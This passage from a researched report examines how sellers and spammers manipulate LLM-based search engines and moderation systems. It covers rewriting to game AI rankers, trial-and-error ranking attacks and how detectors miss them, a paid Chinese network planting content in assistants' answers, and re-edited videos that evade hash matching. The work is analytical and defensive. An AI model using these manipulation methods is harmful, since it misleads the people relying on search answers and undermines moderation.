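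Puerto and colleagues also varied the number of competitors using a style, from one in ten to all ten. The first adopters gained the most, and the average gain fell toward zero as the rest joined, partly because ten products share ten places and cannot all move up. This is saturation, when so many participants use a tactic that it no longer gives any of them an advantage. A seller who doesn't rewrite may still lose places to those who do, so each has a reason to rewrite even if the group gains nothing. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* models outright attacks on rankings as a repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which each player is tempted to attack although all would do better if nobody did, and examines how factors such as the cost of an attack affect whether players hold back.

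### What repeated rewriting does to rankings

If the competitors' gains cancel out, the lasting effects are on the pages and on how much readers can infer about them from a high rank. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 rounds of rewriting in six subject areas, with 20 queries per area and five to ten documents per query.

In each round, one LLM ranked the documents. A simple statistical model then identified which five of 25 measurable features, such as length, readability and density of quotations, were most strongly associated with ranking in the top tenth. A second LLM rewrote about 29% of the other documents to bring them closer to the top tenth on those five features, under instructions not to invent facts. A third LLM scored quality. It came from a different company because LLM judges tend to give higher scores to text from their own model family.

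Gao and colleagues tracked the correlation between a document's quality score and its closeness to the winning profile. The correlation fell in all six areas between the first measurement and the last, by 0.068 on average. The smallest fall was 0.018, for books, and the largest was 0.107, for general web questions. The correlation was weak from the start but still positive in every area at the end. For retail products, it fell from 0.110 to 0.063.

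Average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in retail. But resembling a winner became a poorer guide to quality, as Goodhart's law would predict.

Rewriting toward any goal might have this effect, so Gao and colleagues ran a control in three areas, targeting randomly chosen features instead.

| Subject area | Change in correlation, targets taken from winners | Change in correlation, random targets |
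|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

The control supports their explanation, but not conclusively. In debate, the correlation started at 0.009 in the control and 0.104 in the main run, so the control had much less correlation to lose. In news, random targets produced about a third of the decline.

The ranker stayed fixed throughout the simulation, whereas a real search company can retrain its ranker or change its policies when results deteriorate. The simulated engine also did not retrieve pages, as a real one does, and the simulated writers got clearer feedback about what wins than real writers do. The results are best read as showing what could happen between two updates of a ranking system.

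### Old spam and text written for LLMs

Chen and colleagues tested whether traditional search spam gets into AI-written answers. They collected 1,000 pairs of a search query and a spam page in Google's top 50 results for it. The pages used five old techniques, including link farms, keyword stuffing and cloaking (showing a search engine different content from what people see). The researchers ran every query three times on each of nine generative engines. The engines kept the spam page out of their final citations 99.78% of the time. Most of the filtering happened at retrieval, which stopped 98.2% of the attacks that reached it. The LLM's choice of sources stopped 85.2% of the remainder.

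The study counted a page as blocked if it failed to appear for any reason, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds. ChatGPT didn't search for 76% of the queries, usually because it misclassified the query as a statement. Every page in the sample had already appeared in Google's results for one exact wording of a query. When Chen and colleagues sent the engines' rewritten queries back to Google, 98% of them failed to bring up the spam page. Much of the protection therefore came from rewording the question, and spammers can learn to anticipate the new wording.

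A second experiment tested tactics designed for generative engines. Chen and colleagues built nine groups of 50 small websites promoting invented brands. Seven groups each used one new tactic, one used an old spam technique, and one used neither. They asked the engines for product recommendations from these sites only. If the tactics made no difference, each group would have received about 11% of the recommendations.

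Sites that split their text into shorter blocks did best on most engines and received more than half of the final citations on two engines. On five engines, sites filled with likely rewordings of the question got about twice the share that plain sites got. Sites using the old spam technique got almost nothing.

These figures are shares of the successes, not success rates. They show how the tactics compare when test sites compete only with each other, but not how often such sites would displace genuine ones. ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open the test sites, and another engine retrieved some but cited none in its final answers. Still, defenses against link farms are unlikely to reject a fluent, well-organized page. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) therefore tests defenses against such pages when they carry misinformation.

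### Detecting optimized text

An engine can also inspect the text it retrieves. Nimase and colleagues tested three detectors. The first searched for a list of promotional words and phrases. The second measured how unpredictable the text was to an LLM, which exposes garbled strings. The third used an LLM to judge whether a description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. The word list flagged 6% of the unedited descriptions, so the researchers set the LLM judge's threshold to give the same false-positive rate.

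In the table, a gain of 1 would mean moving from last place to first. The last column shows the gain left after removing every edit that the judge or the word list flagged.

| Method | Gain with no filter | Edits the judge flags | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings computed from the ranker's internal weights (best of three methods) | 0.031 | 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
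| Trial and error against the ranker, first attacking model | 0.179 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| Trial and error against the ranker, second attacking model | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Rewrite combining all styles | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.043 |

Attackers with access to the ranker's internal weights did worst. Their strings were easy to spot and worked poorly when the ranker ran under instructions the attackers hadn't seen. The most effective attackers only needed to submit text and see where it ranked. They had an LLM propose additions, tested them and built on the best, using an average of 74 ranker runs per item. The same LLM gained only 0.053 when it wrote a single addition without feedback. Limiting the number of tries would therefore help, as it does with a noisy test, but that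 is difficult for a search service that anyone can use.

At the threshold where it wrongly flags 6% of honest descriptions, the judge caught only 31% of the rewrites that combined all styles, and most of those it caught had not improved their rank. If 100 of the 1,000 descriptions in a catalog were rewrites of this kind, the judge would correctly flag 31 of them and wrongly flag 54 honest descriptions, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged descriptions would be honest. The judge looks much better on the usual summary statistic, because it scored a random rewrite of this kind as more suspicious than a random original 91% of the time.

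Using both filters works better because they catch different edits, but together they flag 10% of the originals. The right threshold also depends on the catalog, since one that flagged 5% of the originals in four datasets flagged 43% in the fifth. These results may overstate how well the filters work, because none of the attackers was trying to fool the judge.

### A paid network in China

Tang and colleagues studied commercial GEO by ordering two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese vendor and noting which accounts published them. One account was on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and the other was on 360kuai, a content platform run by the search company Qihoo 360.

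Because a paid article has to name the client, the researchers searched for more accounts by client name. They had an LLM pick out likely client names from the accounts' other articles, then searched for those names on the two platforms and on Baijiahao, the search company Baidu's self-publishing platform. They added an account to the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination: writing for several clients, sharing a title with another account promoting the same client, or posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They then used the added accounts to find more client names, and identified 3,755 network accounts in total. Tang and colleagues collected articles from 2,016 of them and set aside 31 genuine news outlets, which left 1,985 accounts with 466,357 inferred paid placements.

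Only the two ordered articles are certain to have been paid for. The title named an identified client in 11% of the placements, and the researchers inferred that the rest were placements from the title's format, a text classifier or the account's history. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles, but most of these articles were placements, which makes chance agreement more likely. Agreement beyond chance was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect).

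In a hand-labeled sample of 72 accounts, 92.3% of those accepted by the rule belonged to the network, and the rule found 92.3% of the network accounts. However, 65 of the 72 were network accounts, so a rule that accepted every account would have been right 90% of the time. The rule wrongly accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts. It also missed accounts that the name searches never reached, and Tang and colleagues estimate that they found about 66% of the reachable network on Bilibili, 74% on Baijiahao and 90% on 360kuai. They describe their counts as lower bounds, but labeling errors could also make the counts too high.

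The evidence of coordination is stronger. For the median client on Bilibili, another account also promoted the client in 61.5% of an account's active weeks, compared with 29.4% if the timing had been random. When paired accounts published the same title on different platforms, the second copy typically appeared 32 minutes after the first. Many Bilibili accounts had names like those of news outlets, but the median account had nine followers, so the articles were evidently meant mainly for software to find.

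Most of the advertising was for ordinary products. Among clients that weren't nationally known brands, 96% of placements promoted legal consumer goods and services, including bicycles, skincare and liver-support tablets. The main group of Bilibili accounts published "listicles", which compare products in a category and usually put the client first. These grew from 16% of its placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search.

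### How much of it reached the answers

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues put nine shopping and service questions to nine AI assistants, including Baidu's Wenxin, DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini. The answers cited 1,580 distinct pages that the researchers could retrieve. Known network accounts had written 4.5% of them. Adding likely copies on other websites raised the share to 7.2%, and adding every page that named the relevant client raised it to 20%. The 20% figure is an upper bound because it includes genuine news and reviews. Wenxin had the highest shares, at 18%, 22% and 38%, partly because it often cites Baidu's own platform, Baijiahao.

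The researchers then asked eight assistants about the product categories of 14 clients with long-running campaigns. Of the 334 answers, 52% named the client and 68% named a leading brand outside the network. The gap is not statistically significant, because answers to the same question tend to agree and there were only 14 questions.

Neither figure measures the effect of the placements. A brand that can pay for a long campaign may also have satisfied customers and genuine reviews, and nobody knows how often the assistants would have named it without the campaign. Clients who published more were not named more often, either among these 14 or in a separate test of 40. In the first set of questions, the assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning it and in 15% of the others, but a well-known brand would produce the same pattern. To isolate the effect, researchers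 would have to place articles for randomly chosen brands and compare those brands with others left alone.

Planted content may affect assistants' answers. The network published 1,185 placements for one bicycle brand through 188 accounts, and many of the placements described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with the client as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs. It is unlikely to have come up with that phrase independently, although the study can't establish which page supplied it. In March 2026, a national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days. The product had no genuine reviews, so the planted material presumably caused the recommendation, but one demonstration doesn't show how often this works.

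The assistants also included unfavorable information about a client. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advisory firm was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that regulators had penalized it. The tests of ChatGPT and Gemini used older models through programming interfaces, so people using the current apps may get different answers.

### Looking at accounts instead of articles

The March broadcast used ranked lists as its example of the problem. Ranked lists fell from 50% of the main Bilibili group's placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall. The bicycle campaign kept using ranked lists until September, then changed within days, with 71 of 80 placements taking other forms. Most of these were "corrections" that called rankings or AI answers misleading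 and then described the brand's "real" standing. The change coincided with a regulator's bulletin about GEO. Tang and colleagues point out that one can't tell from the timing whether the vendor was evading scrutiny or its clients wanted something different.

Either way, a detector trained on ranked lists would have lost much of its value within months. The researchers therefore recommend looking at accounts and the connections between them. Platforms could look for the signs of coordination that revealed the network. An assistant could count pages from one coordinated group as a single source, and consider the account's history as well as the host website's reputation. An article on Baijiahao benefits from the platform's reputation even though no editor has reviewed it, as in parasite SEO.

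This approach should make manipulation harder. A vendor can easily reword an article, but to hide its coordination it has to spread its clients over more accounts and stagger its posts. How much harder is unclear, because nobody has tried the defense on this network. Accounts already seem easy to get, since more than half of those that joined in 2025 had published no placements in the last 60 days of the data. Screening would probably work better on platforms where a new account takes time or money to establish.

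Screening accounts can also hurt honest publishers. The rule initially accepted 51 genuine news outlets that carried sponsored articles. Counting a coordinated group as one source does less harm than banning its accounts, because an outlet grouped by mistake loses some influence but stays online. Google's decision to ignore bad links instead of punishing sites for them has the same advantage.

### Google's rules and China's campaign

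Google extended its spam rules to AI-written answers on May 15, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Its definition of spam already covered attempts to make content rank highly, and it now also covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", Schwartz reports in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Google calls this a clarification in its *Latest documentation updates* (2026), and it published a guide to optimizing for AI features at about the same time. The existing rules, such as the one against scaled content abuse, now explicitly apply to AI answers. Google also warned site owners about buying citations, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *June 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026).

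PPC Land reports that a company could get AI Overviews to call it "the best" in its category simply by publishing an article that ranked it that way, even on its own website. Paid mentions are harder for Google to police. Its policy allows paid links if the publisher marks them with a tag that software can read, but it lists no such tag for a paid mention without a link, which an LLM can read as easily as a linked one.

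Chinese law concentrates on disclosure. According to Tang and colleagues, advertising must be identifiable as advertising, and a 2024 enforcement guide applies this to online articles that promote products without a label. After the March broadcast, the Cyberspace Administration of China started a campaign against AI misuse on April 30, 2026. In a September 2 bulletin, it described malicious marketing through GEO as a form of AI data poisoning. These actions target individual vendors and articles. Tang and colleagues want regulators to target the agencies and their pools of accounts, since removing articles one at a time does little to stop a campaign with 188 accounts.

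Under a disclosure rule, a regulator does not have to judge whether an article is useful or even true, because an unlabeled paid article breaks the rule either way. Google, by contrast, has to judge the owner's purpose. But the regulator has to find out who paid, and payments for articles are as hard to see as payments for links. A label on an article also does little for someone who reads only the AI-written answer, unless the assistant repeats the label.

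### Persuasion and manipulation

Hidden instructions to an LLM are easy to classify as manipulation, because the reader can't see them and they give no reason to prefer the product. Ordinary sales talk is harder to classify. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) describes a hypothetical shop that says it sells "the best and cheapest smartphones" because people are likely to search for those words. An LLM is then likely to recommend the shop, even if the claim is false. Yet matching a page to people's searches is accepted practice in traditional search optimization. To penalize the shop fairly, the search company would have to find out whether its phones are the best and cheapest.

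Researchers often call a rewrite "white-hat", or legitimate, if it only changes the style of the seller's own page. Such a rewrite can still be dishonest, because an LLM told to add statistics to a description may invent them. In the CHASE simulation, an audit found fabricated material in 3.4% of rewrites even though the instructions prohibited it. Nimase and colleagues' judge flagged 74% of the descriptions with added statistics, but it had no way to check which statistics were true.

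A useful test is whether a change improves anything the reader cares about. Shorter paragraphs may make a page easier to read, and a true statistic may help a buyer choose, so an engine has little reason to penalize either. The bicycle campaign fails this test even if every statement about the bicycles was accurate, because 188 coordinated accounts give a false impression of how many people independently recommend the brand. An engine can correct for that without deciding which bicycle is best.

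AI search engines also make ordinary sales talk more misleading when they repeat it in their own words. People discount a shop's claim to be the cheapest because they can see that the shop is making it, and the engine's paraphrase hides the source. An engine can avoid this by saying who made the claim. When Tang and colleagues asked about road bikes, Google AI Overviews named an established rival as the "king" and said the client's title came from commercial promotion.

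## Content moderation: classifiers, coded language and repeat uploads

Email providers had to deal with unwanted advertising long before AI assistants did. By the early 2000s, spammers and spam filters were adapting to each other, which led to one of the first mathematical models of a classifier facing an opponent. Social media platforms later took on a harder task, because they look for many kinds of forbidden material in text, pictures and video, and some of the people who disguise their posts haven't broken any rule.

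### Word probabilities and padded messages

Many early spam filters used a method called naive Bayes, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose "mortgage" appears in 20% of spam messages and 1% of legitimate ones. Its presence multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 20. If "meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate messages, it divides the odds by 10. A message that starts at even odds and contains both words is then 2 to 1 in favor of spam. Another word with the same percentages as "meeting" would make the odds 5 to 1 against. The filter learns the percentages by counting words in messages that people have already sorted.

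Spammers soon padded their messages with innocent words, which lowered the estimated odds that the messages were spam without changing the sales pitch. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled this as a game in *Adversarial Classification*. Like the subjects in Hardt and colleagues' later model, the spammer weighs the drawbacks of changing a message against the value of delivering it. But here only spammers change their messages, and the filter responds to those changes. When a message looks legitimate, the filter identifies the spam messages the spammer would have turned into it and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam.

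The researchers tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. The filter designed to account for added words missed 93 and flagged no legitimate messages. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the adapted filter missed 164 spam messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

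These are best-case results, because the new filter knew the spammer's costs and method, and the spammer didn't expect it to adapt. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue, the spammer's favorite innocent words became suspicious as they appeared in more spam, so the spammer dropped them until they looked innocent again, then went back to them. The filter's performance kept swinging between two levels, but it beat the ordinary filter in every round.

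Retraining on recent mail can make a filter worse. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) gives an example with two filters. The filter in use misclassifies 20% of messages, and the alternative would misclassify only 5% of the same messages. But if the provider switches, senders adapt and the new filter misclassifies 25%. The old filter would misclassify 90% of the adapted messages, so the provider sees no reason to switch back. This is an extreme case, built to prove a theorem, but any provider that compares filters on mail written to beat the current one risks the same mistake.

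### Why sender records outlasted word lists

Email providers still examine what a message says, but they now rely heavily on who sent it. Authentication checks whether a message comes from the domain it names. Under the SPF standard, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under the DKIM standard, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against a key the domain's owner has published.

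Spammers can pass both checks by registering a domain and setting it up properly. Their mail then counts toward that domain's reputation, which depends partly on how often recipients report its messages as spam. Authentication is useful mainly because it stops spammers from using another domain's good reputation.

A spammer can change a word instantly and for free, but building a good sending record takes weeks of sending mail that people want. Spam is also profitable only in volume, and the more of it a domain sends, the more complaints the provider can use to identify it. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail, and Google told them to keep spam complaints below 0.3% of messages. A spammer can exceed that limit even if an LLM rewrites every message.

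Sender records have weaknesses too. Someone who hijacks an account gains its good reputation, and an honest new sender starts with none, as an honest new website does under TrustRank. Providers limit the damage from both by restricting how much mail an account or new domain can send at first.

### Matching known material

Social media platforms use two main tools, and the simpler one recognizes material already identified as forbidden. CNN (2019) describes how it works for video. Software picks out key frames, turns each into a hash, a string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, and stores the hashes in a database. When someone uploads a video, the software hashes it the same way and looks for matches. The platform can then block a matching upload before anyone sees it.

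To catch repeat uploads of a picture, moderators need hashes that are similar for similar pictures, so that a slightly cropped or compressed copy still matches. The hashes that programmers use to check files don't work for this, because they change completely if a single pixel changes. PDQ, an image-matching program that Facebook released in 2019, turns each picture into a 256-bit hash. Facebook suggested counting two pictures as a match if their hashes differ by no more than about 30 bits. A looser limit would catch more heavily edited copies but also more unrelated pictures.

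On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. Fewer than 200 people watched it live, and about 4,000 had seen it before Facebook removed it. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) explains that Facebook then hashed the video so that its software would remove similar copies. In the first 24 hours, the company blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others after people had posted them. YouTube recorded up to one attempted upload of the video per second, according to *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* (The Atlantic, 2019).

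Of the copies Facebook found, it stopped about 80% before anyone could see them. Its true success rate was lower because it missed other copies, though nobody knows how many.

In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen (2019), then a Facebook vice president, attributes the misses to the number of different versions of the video. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct ones. One group of users kept re-editing the video to defeat detection, and many others made matching harder by accident, for example by filming a television with a phone. Facebook responded by also matching the soundtrack, which was often still recognizable when the picture had changed too much to match. It also shared its fingerprints of the video with other companies through an industry database.

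The copies Facebook removed on the first day averaged nearly 1,900 for each of the 800 versions. Fingerprint matching works well when each version is uploaded many times, because once a version has been identified, the system can catch every later copy of it. It would have done much worse if every uploader had made a new edit, and editing software has since made that easier. Seven weeks after the attack, CNN showed Facebook two edited copies that were still on the site and matched none of the 900 versions the company had hashed by then. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop an early image-matching system, told CNN that Facebook's hashing "doesn't work the way it is supposed to". The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports finding copies about a year after the attack.

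Matching also doesn't show why someone is sharing a video. Rosen says some people posted the video to denounce the attack. Facebook avoided the problem by banning every copy, including excerpts in news reports. Few rules are that simple, and a platform that allows a clip in journalism but not in propaganda needs more than a fingerprint to distinguish the two uses.

### Scoring new material

A classifier can assess posts that nobody has seen before. People first label many examples as allowed or forbidden, and the software learns which features distinguish them. It then scores each new post. A platform might automatically remove posts with very high scores, send those with medium scores to human reviewers and leave the rest alone.

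Facebook's classifiers did not flag the Christchurch broadcast. Rosen explains that the classifiers needed thousands of examples of similar footage, which didn't exist. Making them more sensitive might have flooded reviewers with harmless videos of people playing shooting games. The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook handled it under slower procedures because, at the time, it fast-tracked reports on recently ended broadcasts only if they concerned suicide.

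Classifiers for written and spoken language have more examples to learn from, but users change their wording to evade them. On TikTok and elsewhere, people write "unalive" instead of "kill", or misspell words about sex, a practice known as algospeak. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators who used it. Many made videos about sex education, gay and transgender life or mental health, and believed the software had penalized them for using certain words, regardless of context. TikTok had flagged one creator's educational video about sexual assault as harassment, apparently because it contained the word "harassment".

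The researchers had recruited people who used coded language, so the interviews can't show how often TikTok made such mistakes, but they do explain why honest users disguise their posts. Deutsche Welle, the German public broadcaster, also alters spellings because TikTok flagged some of its legitimate reports, according to *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs*. Klug says in the same article that TikTok soon learns a new spelling and people switch to another. If TikTok learns the spelling from posts by educators and reporters as well as rule-breakers, it may penalize the educators and reporters again.

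Users often don't know whether coded language is necessary. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) reports that YouTube, Meta and TikTok deny having lists of banned words. In August 2025, thousands of people called protests against US immigration raids a "music festival" to get past supposed censorship. The linguist Adam Aleksic found no evidence that platforms were suppressing protest videos. The joke attracted viewers, and the videos' success convinced people that the censorship was real. In early 2026, some American users claimed that TikTok's new owners were suppressing political topics. Researchers again found no evidence of this, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

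These suspicions have some basis. Meta openly reduced the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025, and leaked documents from 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress posts by users they considered ugly or poor. A creator whose video does badly can't tell whether the platform limited its reach or viewers found it dull. Keeping rules secret is meant to make them harder to game, but here it leads people to evade rules that may not exist.

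Coded language, unlike padding in an email, only works if the audience understands it. The comedian Alex Pearlman told the BBC that many viewers didn't know whom he meant when he called Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man". In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tested seven language models, including older ones such as GPT-4o, and found that disguising false claims more heavily generally made them harder both to detect and to understand. The need to be understood limits people who want to reach the general public much more than closed groups that share a code.

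### The arithmetic of false flags

Suppose users publish a million posts, and 10,000 of them (1%) break a rule. A classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It makes 9,500 correct flags and 19,800 wrong ones, so only about a third of its flags are right. This happens even though the classifier is fairly accurate on both kinds of post, because innocent posts outnumber rule-breaking ones 99 to 1.

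The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time, except in the last row, where the platform flags only posts with very high scores. The figures in that row are illustrative.

| Situation, per million posts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| Disguises reduce the share caught to 60% | 6,000 | 19,800 | 23% |
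| Only 0.1% of posts break the rule | 950 | 19,980 | 5% |
| Stricter threshold catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 7,000 | 990 | 88% |

When rule-breakers disguise their posts, the platform catches fewer of them but wrongly flags just as many innocent users' posts as before. If it lowers its threshold to catch the disguised posts, it will also flag more innocent ones.

Human review corrects most false flags but takes time. At a minute per post, checking the 29,300 flags in the original example takes about 490 hours, 330 of them on posts that didn't break the rule. Reading every post would take 16,700 hours. If reviewers judge 95% of the flagged posts correctly, they remove 9,025 posts that broke the rule and 990 that didn't, so about one removal in ten is a mistake.

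Meta gave a similar estimate for its own platforms in January 2025, when it said that one or two in every ten of its removals may have been mistakes. It announced that it would focus its software on serious violations and require more confidence before removing other posts, a move toward the last row of the table. Meta later reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, bullying and violent content became slightly more common on Facebook.

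### LLM moderators and AI-generated spam

An LLM can help with mistaken flags because it can read the rule along with the post. A conventional classifier needs new labeled examples when a rule changes, but a platform can give an LLM the new wording. An LLM can also consider context, such as whether a video mentions harassment in order to explain it. Meta said in 2025 that it had started using LLMs for a second opinion before removing some posts. TikTok reported in its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* that it was piloting them to improve accuracy and speed.

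There is little public evidence of how well this works, but it could help a lot. In the original example, suppose an LLM checks all 29,300 flags, keeps 95% of the correct ones and dismisses 80% of the wrong ones. That leaves 9,025 correct flags and 3,960 wrong ones, so the share that is correct rises from 32% to 70%. This assumes that the LLM can recognize the classifier's mistakes. If both misread the same slang, the LLM's check adds little. An LLM moderator also has to withstand prompt injection.

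Spammers can also use LLMs to word each comment differently at almost no cost, so platforms can't catch the comments by matching identical text. Like email providers, platforms therefore look at how accounts behave, including whether supposedly separate accounts act together. Meta said it had penalized about 500,000 accounts for spammy behavior or fake engagement in the first half of 2025, and had removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated well-known creators. In July 2025, YouTube clarified that creators can't earn advertising money from mass-produced, repetitive videos. These measures, like Google's rule against scaled content abuse, apply whether or not AI made the content, so platforms' figures don't show how much of the problem AI is causing.

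YouTube's rule also removes the motive for much AI-generated spam by withholding the advertising money it is made to earn, and creators whose videos YouTube misjudges can still keep them online. The rule does nothing to stop people who spread propaganda or run scams, since they make no money from YouTube's advertisements.

### Appeals and reversals in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced the most detailed public data on automated moderation. It requires platforms to give users reasons for moderation decisions, and the largest platforms file these reasons in a public database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) notes that the database records separately whether software detected a post and whether software decided what to do about it. Many posts that software finds still go to a person. *Trading nuance for scale?*, an analysis of the database, found that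 automated moderation tended to be faster than human moderation and to apply the same decision across the EU more consistently. This consistency may also mean that the software misses local context.

The European Commission says platforms must also report the error rates of their automated systems. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that in the second half of 2025, TikTok's software dealt with 93.8% of violating content in the EU without prior human review, and that TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. That is much better than the one-third in the worked example, presumably because TikTok acts automatically only when its software is very confident. But TikTok reported 112 million removals, so an error rate of 2.4% would still mean about 2.5 million wrong decisions in six months. The accuracy figure also doesn't count violations the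 software missed.

TikTok cut its human moderation staff for the EU by 41%, from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). It removed about 104 million uploads in that half-year. If its moderators had checked every removal, each would have handled more than 200 per working day, in addition to the posts they reviewed and left up.

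Users can appeal to the platform first. They appealed 165 million decisions in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). People who think they followed the rules are more likely to appeal, so 30% can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions. A platform may also have a low reversal rate because it handles appeals badly or makes them hard to file, even if it makes many mistakes. The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions breaks the DSA, the law firm Slaughter and May reports.

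Users can then take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which covers six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it reviewed the content in nearly 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). That figure includes both decisions to remove posts and decisions to leave up posts that someone had reported, which accounted for over 2,100 of the cases. The center disagreed with 52% of the removals and 63% of the decisions to leave posts up. Although these figures come only from cases that users chose to pursue, they suggest that moving the threshold for removal wouldn't solve the platforms' problems, because raising it would leave up more hate speech and lowering it would remove more legitimate posts.

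Independent review is also slow. The center took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and platforms don't have to follow it. A Czech photographer who challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in December 2025 got the picture back in March 2026. That delay may be acceptable for art, but it is too long for a post about an election or a protest.

In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't provide the content, so the center decided for the user by default. Most of these cases were about suspended accounts. The center received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspensions but got enough material to review fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of those. Platforms sometimes told the center that they couldn't find the post that had led to a suspension. Counting the default decisions would raise the center's reversal rate from 59% to 88%, but nobody outside the platforms had examined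 whether the platforms' decisions in those cases were right.

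## Job applications: what happened when AI wrote the cover letters

Email providers and social media platforms came to rely less on a message's content and more on who sent it. Employers on Freelancer.com, a large site for short-term remote work, made a similar shift after applicants began using LLMs to write cover letters. The site records every application, price and click, so economists can measure the change better there than in ordinary hiring.

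An employer on the site posts a job, such as repairing a web page, and freelancers reply with a price and a short letter. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, the economist Anaïs Galdin says employers receive about 60 applications within a few minutes. Almost none of the applicants have worked for that employer before. A letter that addressed the details of the job used to stand out because the freelancer had to read the post and write something new, which made the letter a costly signal of the kind Spence described.

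### How much a tailored letter was worth

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. An LLM scored the cover letters on nine questions. Five were about tailoring to the job, such as whether the writer had read the post and understood the goal of the task, and four were about general quality, such as grammar and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, but a letter got no credit for it if it was nearly identical to another letter by the same person. In a test sample, the LLM's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

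They measured effort as the time between a freelancer's first click on the job post and the application. That time averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

In that period, a letter scoring one standard deviation higher (about 3 points on an 18-point scale) improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average price was $149. Employers seem to have responded to the tailoring in particular, since general writing quality had no clear effect on hiring. Freelancers scored higher on the letters they spent longer on. Those who spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, so employers could learn something from a tailored letter about how the person would work.

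In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that writes a letter from the job post and the freelancer's profile in one click. Employers can't see who used it. The table compares figures from before and after ChatGPT's release. The "after" figures cover late March to July 2024, except for the number of applications, which covers the whole period after the release.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After |
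|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average letter score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as a one-standard-deviation better letter | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut worth as much as a one-standard-deviation better reputation | $28 | $46 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result when the letter scores 3 points higher | +5 percentage points | None |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result when the freelancer spends twice as long applying | +3.5 percentage points | +3.2 percentage points |

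Employers still gave tailored letters some weight in 2024, although the letters no longer predicted a good result. The time a freelancer spent on a letter predicted success almost as well as before, but employers couldn't see that time and could no longer infer it from the letter. Among letters written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored lower on average.

Cover letter scores varied more in 2024 than before ChatGPT, presumably because only some freelancers used AI. This resembles the muddling that Frankel and Kartik described.

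Before ChatGPT, a letter scoring 3 points higher raised the chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the site introduced its own tool. The timing points to LLMs as the cause, but a comparison of two periods can't rule out others, and the later figures on job results come from only 1,659 hires.

### A simulated market without letters

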